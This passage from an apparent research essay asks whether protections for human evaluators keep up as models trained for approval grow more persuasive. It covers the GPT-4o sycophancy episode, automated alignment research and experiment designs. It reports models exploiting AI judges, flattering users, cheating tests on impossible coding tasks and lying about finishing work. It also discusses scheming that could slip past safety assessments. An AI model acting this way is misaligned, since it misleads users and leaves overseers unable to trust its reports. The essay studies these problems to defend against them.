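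A more capable model could worsen both numbers by finding tricks faster and making them harder to detect. Better critics could improve the second number. The experiments described so far suggest that both effects occur. After researchers retrained the AI judge to reject meaningless strings, the old strings stopped working, but a new search found others that worked. The DeepMind critic kept its judge reliable for much longer than a fixed critic did, but it also found ways to exploit the judge. No one seems to have repeated either kind of experiment with human evaluators and increasingly capable models, so we do not know which effect grows faster.

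Updating feedback has the best chance of keeping up with a model's persuasion when the truth comes out later regardless of what evaluators believed. If a program crashes or a court rejects a reading of a lease, developers can correct the original reward. They may have to wait months for such evidence, and the model can exploit the error until then. When a mistake, such as a subtly bad recommendation that nobody compares with the alternative, never comes to light, new feedback does not interrupt the exploitation even briefly, because the new ratings contain the same error.

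## What protection costs and what a delay is worth

What a developer gives up to protect its evaluators matters most when rivals skip the protection and their models look better to customers. It also affects how long the developer can keep protecting them. Some researchers think a few years of protection might be enough, because better methods could replace human ratings by then.

### What each limit gives up

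| Protection | What the developer gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tight cap on optimization | Improvement that more selection would have brought | With accurate scores, keeping the best of 4 answers instead of 16 loses 42% of the gain |
| Word limit | Explanations that help evaluators recognize good work | The model can't say which clause of a 40-page lease settles the question |
| Larger panel | Money and experts' time | Each answer needs 25 judgments instead of one |
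| Strict voting rule | Good answers that a few evaluators dislike | Unanimity among nine evaluators rejects 61% of good answers |
| Waiting for real outcomes | Speed | A court may take months to rule on a lease |

The 42% figure assumes that true quality is normally distributed, so that the best of 16 answers is 1.77 standard deviations above average and the best of 4 is 1.03 above. A cap sacrifices less quality when evaluators are unreliable, because more selection would have brought less improvement. In the lease example, stopping at n = 5 loses no quality, because true quality is lower at n = 16. But if evaluators looked up the clause and gave confident wrong answers the 1 they deserve, the developer could safely keep the best of 16 and reach an average quality of 8.0, compared with 7.0 under the cap.

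Better evaluation can be expensive. Suppose an expert charges $60 an hour and takes 20 minutes per comparison, about as long as the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment spent on each question. Having one expert judge each of 300,000 comparisons would cost $6 million. Having 25 experts judge each one would cost $150 million and take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 people working full-time for a year, and finding enough qualified people may be harder than raising the money. A developer who used all 25 experts for a random tenth of the comparisons and one expert for the rest would pay about $20 million.

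It is easy to overestimate the harm of a word limit, because a limit can lower evaluators' accuracy without weakening the feedback they give for training. In the quiz experiment, people chose the right answer 70.2% of the time on their own. With a version of Claude that argued for the right answer 90% of the time, they would have reached 79.7%, so banning its arguments seems to lower accuracy by 9.5 points. But training depends on how much more often evaluators approve right answers than wrong ones. When Claude argued, people chose the answer it defended 82.4% of the time if it was right and 44.9% if it was wrong, a gap of 37.5 points. Without its arguments, they chose right answers 70.2% of the time and wrong ones 29.8%, a gap of 40.4 points. On these figures, the ban would not have weakened the feedback, because the extra accuracy came from people trusting a model that was usually right.

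A ban would cost more where evaluators can look up what a model points to, as they can with a lease.

### Why rivals matter

A developer that protects its evaluators can have the better product and still lose a comparison with a rival. Suppose one developer in the lease example stops at the best of 5 answers to protect its evaluators, and a rival keeps the best of 16. The first developer's answers have an average true quality of 7.0, and the rival's 6.1. But tenants who never look up the clause rate them 7.0 and 7.6 on average. If these tenants compare one answer from each company, they prefer the rival's 31% of the time, prefer the first developer's 7% of the time, and rate the two equally otherwise.

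A protection can also make a model less capable. Christiano's low-bandwidth overseers, who each see only a small piece of a question, are an extreme example. In a forum exchange with Wei Dai, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, wrote that such an overseer "seems unlikely to be competitive to me". Hubinger preferred letting overseers see more while filtering out dangerous inputs. Dai recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between the low-bandwidth version and one that shows overseers more.

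Hubinger's doubt is reasonable because some strategies work for reasons that are very hard to discover. If evaluators approve only what they can understand piece by piece, the model can't use those strategies, but a rival that rewards results can. Rewarding results is safe only if evaluators can tell good results from ones that just look good, so the rival also takes on more risk of exploitation.

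Irving faced the same trade-off with ε, the share of human errors that the debate protocol allows for. Dai asked how to choose ε when many questions have no known answer to check people against. Irving suggested that larger and more expert teams could check some of the answers, or that developers could raise ε until it starts to slow the work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to need the same approach for other safety settings that reduce capability.

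This procedure finds the strongest protection that still leaves the model useful. It cannot show whether that protection is strong enough, so a developer with no margin could follow it without noticing a problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval outweighing experts' doubts is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward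 signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A modest increase in the weight given to users' ratings can make training encourage flattery. Suppose the main signal deducts 1 point for flattery and users' ratings add 1.5. If the ratings carry 35% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by about 0.1 points. At 45%, it raises the reward by about 0.1.

The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. It also did well in an A/B test, which gave it to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But it seemed wrong to the team responsible for ChatGPT's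 tone, who thought it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI had no conclusive test for sycophancy before launch, so it had to choose between favourable numbers and the impressions of a few experts. It chose the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The expert testers noticed a problem, but their review didn't protect users because OpenAI was free to overrule it and the testers had little evidence to counter the measurements. If most users enjoyed the flattery, a larger A/B test would only have made the wrong result look more certain. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with, for example, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing.

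In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it could worsen flattery that they come to depend on, since the rejected version had also scored well on how often users returned.

Going back to an older version also involved a trade-off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version that OpenAI restored was still sycophantic, as the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

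In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

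The users who missed the old model were vocal but may have been few. By early 2026, when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Most people probably use whichever model a product offers by default, so that figure doesn't prove that everyone else preferred the newer models.

This happened without a superhuman persuader. The April version used ordinary flattery, so clumsily that users were mocking it within days. The case is stronger evidence about developers than about models, because a company that knew about sycophancy, and had experts who noticed it, still released the version that won more approval.

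### When protection pays for itself

Unreliable feedback also makes products worse, so protecting evaluators can benefit a company commercially. The critic in the DeepMind experiment and the frequent audits that Wang, Du and colleagues tested both led to better models. If OpenAI had blocked the launch of its April update, it would have avoided a public embarrassment and an emergency withdrawal.

Whether customers reward protection depends on how many mistakes they discover. Suppose tenants lower a confident answer's score from 9 to 1 when they find out it was wrong. If they discover none of the wrong answers, the rival averages 7.6 and the more careful developer 7.0. If they discover all of them, the rival averages 5.3 and the careful developer 6.2. The two companies score the same when tenants discover about 41% of the wrong answers.

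In April 2025, users noticed the flattery and complained within days, so OpenAI had an immediate commercial reason to remove it. The benefits of GPT-5's restraint were harder for most customers to see. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a week, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A model that stops encouraging delusions helps those people greatly, but a much larger group may notice only that it has become less friendly. Usage figures include both groups, but the people helped most are too few to affect the totals much.

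Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that doesn't show up in its usage figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI was facing five wrongful death suits by November 2025. But courts act long after training is over, and only when someone can trace the harm to the product.

More persuasive models would weaken the commercial case for protecting evaluators, because customers discover fewer wrong answers when a model is better at making them convincing. In the lease example, a model that reduced the share of discovered mistakes from 60% to 20% would move the advantage from the careful developer to its rival. Market pressure would then favour protection while persuasion is weak and easy to spot, but would push developers to drop it as persuasion improves.

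Three things can keep protection worthwhile for a developer at that stage. Customers may be able to check results, as companies do when they run the code a model writes. Independent testers may publish errors that customers would miss. Or regulators may require every developer to meet the same standard, so that none loses customers by meeting it. Without any of these, a developer pays for protection that its customers cannot see.

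### Why a delay might be enough

A protection that eventually fails could still be very valuable if developers need it only until they find a replacement. One hope is to train AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Those systems would then develop better ways to check AI work than asking people which answer they prefer.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that developers could first automate empirical alignment research, such as testing whether a method detects deception in a model. Conceptual research is harder to automate safely because people can evaluate it mostly by thinking about it, which is a weaker check. Developers could use the automated empirical research to do a huge amount of work on scalable oversight, on tools that reveal a model's internal reasoning, and on other ways of evaluating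 conceptual research. Human feedback would then have to be reliable only on the easier tasks, and only at the start.

In Christiano's approach, groups of model copies help to train the next model. Hubinger similarly expected people to be useful in this process mainly until the model had learned to break questions down properly, and then to drop out fairly quickly.

The drawbacks of protection also matter less for this purpose. A model that does research inside a company doesn't have to please customers, so the company can give it strict limits and expensive reviewers, and accept slower work, as long as it still produces useful research.

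A protection against AI persuasion fails when models reach a certain level of capability, so how long it lasts depends on how fast models improve. If it will work for two more generations of models, it lasts two years when a generation takes a year and six months when a generation takes three months. AI researchers could get more safety work done in those months, but they could also speed up the arrival of the next generation. To make the protection last longer, a developer may therefore have to hold back more capable models while rivals release theirs.

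### Research that convinces its reviewers

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and colleagues at UK AISI, challenges the plan at its most important step. In the version they examine, each generation of AI agents helps produce a safety assessment of the next. The assessment estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, developers use the new agents for work that includes assessing the following generation.

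Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI agents doing the research are not scheming. They worry that assessing safety requires tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model a chance to cause a catastrophe just to see how it behaves. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model.

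If developers train agents on people's approval of such judgments, the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers don't catch, just as selecting for approval favours convincing wrong answers about leases. Reviewers may be especially slow to question a mistake that makes a model look safer because, as Irving wrote, "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

AI agents doing research may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers can easily fix that once they see it, but they may miss a subtler clue. They will also have less time to look for one if agents produce far more research than people do.

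Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study always gives a reassuring result if the model is safe, and does so half the time if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would give reassuring results either way, the probability is about 9%. A hundred more studies with the same assumption would hardly lower it. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to produce studies with this problem.

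In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and they gave this up after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers could release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

Bowkis and colleagues offer some evidence that models already misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. People could catch many of these errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues infer that errors will become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify. This is plausible, but they have not tested it by running an automated research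 programme.

### When each side is right

The two arguments differ mainly over which research tasks people can check. Suppose AI agents build a detector for lies told by AI models. Researchers can train some models to lie on known occasions and count how many lies the detector finds. This test hardly depends on human approval, so a delay that allows more of this work is useful. Someone must then decide whether the detector will also work on a more capable model that learned to lie in some other way. The test results can't settle that question, and a persuasive report could mislead the people who decide.

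A delay is therefore enough if developers can test the replacement for human feedback against known answers, and if success on those tests reliably carries over to cases nobody can check. They must also finish this work before the protection fails on the judgments that remain. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such generalization could solve the problem, but they argue that developers cannot confirm it directly when they cannot evaluate the real task. Developers would instead need a good theory of how training generalizes or a better form of oversight.

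The objection is strongest if the decisive judgments are the hardest ones to check. A protection's margin differs from task to task. The same panel and word limit might work for two more generations of models on questions about leases while already failing on safety assessments. A developer who measured the margin on leases would think there was plenty of time left, and would use that time to produce research that the evaluators could no longer judge.

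A delay still has value. Human researchers can use the extra time themselves, though reviewers miss errors in their work too. Agents can run experiments whose results can be checked, while people limit how much any conclusion depends on an agent's interpretation of those results. Developers can also refuse to release a model when the evidence is merely convincing. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 suggests that this is difficult when the measurements look good and the only people with doubts can't yet explain them.

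## Measurements that could tell the two views apart

To test whether protection can keep up with increasingly capable models or only delays failure, researchers would need a series of such models. They would train each model for human approval under several levels of evaluator protection and count how often evaluators approve wrong answers. Nobody appears to have run the full experiment, but researchers have tried most of its parts.

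### An experiment with hidden answers

The tasks need answers that the researchers know and the evaluators don't. For questions about leases, researchers could write the leases themselves and plant traps in them, such as an appendix that cancels a clause in the main text. They would hide the answers from the evaluators and from the training process and use them only for scoring, as Kenton and colleagues did with mathematics problems.

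The experiment would compare six generations of models under three levels of protection:

- With no protection, one evaluator judges each answer, and the researchers limit neither its length nor the optimization.
- With a fixed protection, three evaluators vote on each answer, explanations stop at 55 words, and the cap on optimization is the same for every generation.
- With a growing protection, the researchers add an AI critic from the same generation as the model and as many expert audits as they need to keep false approvals down. They record what all of it costs.

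The researchers would train each model under each protection twice, to see how much the results vary by chance. If evaluators judged 20,000 answers per run and each judgment took ten minutes, the work would take 280,000 hours. At $60 an hour, that is about $17 million, not counting audits and computing.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes on the same questions, which could hide an increase in persuasion. For each generation, the researchers should choose questions that the model gets right 60% of the time before training, then compare models when training has brought them to 75%. All the models are then equally useful, and a quarter of their answers are wrong. If a model never reaches 75% under a protection, the protection leaves no margin and the researchers should record a failure. Training should also continue past 75%, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers would not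 know when to stop.

Harder questions are harder to evaluate, so every generation of models should also answer one common set of questions. If false approvals rise only on the harder questions, the difficulty of those questions explains the rise better than the models' skill at persuasion.

Evaluators could eliminate false approvals by rejecting everything. To prevent this from looking like success, they should rate their confidence that each answer is right from 0 to 100. Researchers can then set the cutoff for approval so that 80% of right answers pass, and count the wrong answers that also pass.

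Each generation also needs a training run that rewards right answers directly. Wang added such runs to the experiment with small models and AI judges, where training for the judges' approval had hardly improved accuracy. Rewarding right answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges had probably held it back. The smaller model made no clear gain even when rewarded for right answers, so its earlier lack of progress was not evidence against the judges.

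### What each view predicts

Researchers should write down the predictions before training starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

| View | False approvals under the fixed protection | False approvals under the growing protection | Growing protection's share of training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed protection always works | Flat | Flat | No increase needed |
| Protection can grow with the models | Rising | Flat | Constant or levelling off |
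| Protection only delays failure | Rising | Rising at any affordable cost | Keeps climbing if developers try to hold the rate flat |

Suppose the experiment produced these invented results, with the first three columns of percentages showing the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved.

| Generation | No protection | Fixed protection | Growing protection | Growing protection's share of training costs |
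|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 47% | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| 3 | 55% | 26% | 22% | 7% |
| 4 | 61% | 32% | 20% | 9% |
| 5 | 70% | 35% | 21% | 12% |
| 6 | 76% | 40% | 21% | 16% |

Under the fixed protection, false approvals rise by about 4 points per generation, compared with 7 points without it, so the protection slows the rise but doesn't stop it. The growing protection holds the rate near 20%, but its cost as a share of the training budget quadruples over the six generations. At that pace, it would reach 64% of the budget after five more generations and exceed the whole budget after seven, so these results support delay. If the share had levelled off at 7%, the same approval rates would support scaling, so approval rates alone can't tell the two views apart.

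The number of generations needed depends on how widely the results scatter around the trend. If evaluators approve about 20% of 400 wrong answers, chance alone adds 2 percentage points of scatter. Differences between models add more, which a larger sample does not remove. When Wang compared three AI judges of similar size from different model families, training cut their rates of rejecting wrong answers by 37%, 67% and 85%.

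If the total scatter is 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the slope extends 27 points on either side of the estimate with three generations, 5.8 with four, 3.0 with five, 2.0 with six and 1.1 with eight. Three generations are nearly useless because researchers have to estimate both the slope and the scatter from the same three results. A rise of 4 points per generation becomes clear only with the fifth. Even with six, researchers could not rule out a rise of 2 points per generation in false approvals under the growing protection, which would double them in ten generations.

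Developers could supply old models they have kept, so researchers would not have to wait for six new generations. But developers change their training methods between generations, so a trend across old models would mix the effects of capability and training method.

### Sandwiching experiments

The design builds on sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experiment. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, without expert help, until they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts then check the results. If the method has failed, the researchers revise it and try again. They are looking for a method that works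 the first time, because nobody will be able to check the work of a model that surpasses the experts.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, in which the model did not learn from the participants and answer keys replaced the experts. People who could talk to the model got 75% of difficult exam questions right, compared with 57% on their own and 66% for the model with its best prompting. On questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, people with the model got 77% right, compared with 49% on their own and 67% for the model. But when participants pooled their answers, the ones they were most confident in were still wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% on the stories. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so the experiment could not show whether they would have noticed a failing method by themselves.

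More recent studies use parts of the same design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without enough expertise in software development guided a model towards what they wanted, and experts judged how close the result came. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences with or without an AI fact-checker, which came with a warning that it could be misleading.

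The table shows which parts of the proposed experiment some of the closest studies cover.

| Study | Who judged | Models judged | Trained for the judges' approval | Protections compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | People | One | No | Talking to the model, or no help |
| Wen and colleagues | People | One per task | Yes | None |
| Recchia and colleagues | People | One per experiment | No | Arguments for both answers; a list of points to check |
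| Carro and colleagues | People and AI models | One | No | Debate; a single adviser; group decisions |
| Kenton and colleagues | A weaker AI model | One | Yes | A critic, with or without a reply |
| Wang | AI models | Two sizes | Yes | Judges of different ability |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | AI models | Five | No | A critic |

None of these studies trained a model for people's approval under more than one level of protection. The test that limited AI messages to human length involved no such training, and Engels and colleagues used only AI overseers. So no study appears to have tested any protection for human evaluators against a model trained for their approval, even for a single generation of models.

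Results with AI judges cannot simply fill these gaps. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate but reduced the accuracy of a small Gemma model from 72% to 48%. AI judges also differ from each other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a critic reduced false approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points in three pairs of models but did not help in the other two, where the judge checked the work much less often when there was a critic and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Human evaluators might respond like the judges in either group.

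### When nobody knows the answer

Researchers can plant answers in leases, but not in open research questions, where false approvals may matter most. Irving (2025) wrote in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that assumptions about human error should be "verifiable via experiment". Wei Dai questioned how anyone could verify ε, the share of human errors that the debate protocol allows for, without known answers.

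Irving suggested comparing ordinary evaluators with a more expert team. This gives "some purchase on ε", but only if developers know which mixture of questions to test, which Irving called hard. Developers can at least observe which questions trained debaters put to people, although further training may change those questions.

A better team helps, but it misses any error it shares with the evaluators. Suppose evaluators are wrong on 10% of questions and the team catches 70% of those errors. The measured error rate is then 7%. If a more persuasive model raises the true rate to 12% but also fools the team more often, so the team catches only a third of the errors, the measured rate falls to 4%. The developer would think the evaluators had improved. Researchers should therefore test the team on questions with planted answers with each new generation of models, and assume that it does worse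 on questions without planted answers.

Specialists can also help with questions that none of them can answer alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy from complementary labels, which only mark a particular answer as wrong. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that it picked the ruled-out answer. If it picks the ruled-out answer on 10% of all questions, it is wrong on about 30%. The specialists must be right about the answers they rule out, and the method requires a fixed set of possible answers, which a safety assessment rarely has.

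### Other ways to get a misleading result

Evaluators' own knowledge can make a protection look better than it is. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each task and excluded one from each group who, working alone, scored far higher than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories). Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that the remaining participants' knowledge still inflated the results.

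Evaluators' prior knowledge could also create a false trend in the proposed experiment. Evaluators might know many of the answers to the early models' questions and few of the answers to the later models' questions, so false approvals would rise even if the models became no more persuasive. Researchers can check for this by asking evaluators for their own answers before showing them the model's. Carro and colleagues did this, so they could measure how often a debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

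Researchers can't test evaluators against models that don't exist yet, but they can imitate a larger gap in ability by choosing evaluators with less expertise or giving them less time. However, a novice facing today's model may make different mistakes from an expert facing a superhuman one. UK AISI suggests having people play the AI systems in protocols that current models cannot carry out. In earlier studies of this kind at OpenAI, dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language. Such tests can expose a weakness early but can't show how often a future model would exploit it.

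A trend can also change abruptly. Wang cites earlier work in which more capable agents suddenly began to exploit faulty rewards, and notes that comparing two model sizes cannot rule out such a jump. A flat rate over six generations would make a jump in the seventh less likely but could not rule it out either.

Models that intend to mislead might behave differently from those that discover a trick by accident. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of this by instructing models to give wrong answers. Training for the judge's approval overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as it did without the instruction, probably because solving the problems was the easier way to win approval. They left it to later work to test models that had learned to mislead.

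Short studies miss effects that build up slowly. Most or all participants judged only one debate in the study by Carro and colleagues and in the detective-story study by Liu and colleagues. An evaluator who works with a model for months may come to trust it. A commenter on Irving's post added that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and UK AISI warns that people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they check is fine. In the proposed experiment, a quarter of the answers are wrong, which would keep evaluators unusually alert. A separate version should use the same evaluators for months, with only 2% of answers wrong. The evaluators would then have to make 20,000 judgments, instead of 1,600, to see 400 wrong answers.

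### Findings that should change minds

Some results should change people's minds before anyone completes the whole experiment.

People who expect protection to scale should take the detective-story experiment seriously, and researchers should repeat it with opponents who can respond to the rhetoric. If rhetoric still moves verdicts by about 9 points, and by more with each generation of debaters, debate will be a poor basis for protection that scales. The repeat would need more participants than the original, because Liu and colleagues' estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7 to 11 points but none was statistically significant by itself. Optimists should also become more doubtful if holding false approvals steady takes a larger share of training budgets in each of several generations.

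The case that protection is only temporary would be much weaker if a critic that learns alongside the model protected people as well as it protected DeepMind's AI judge, and continued to do so over the next few generations of models at the same share of training costs. How fast the judge's reliability declines matters more here than how reliable it is at first. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge and let the model reply to the critic, the judge made more errors from the start, but its reliability declined about as slowly as the stronger judge's had when the model couldn't reply.

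Researchers could begin by testing human evaluators against two old generations of models, both with the fixed protection and without it. Running each combination twice would take about 53,000 hours of judging and cost about $3.2 million. Two generations cannot establish a trend, but the repeated runs would show how much results vary by chance, and therefore the smallest number of generations that the full experiment could need.
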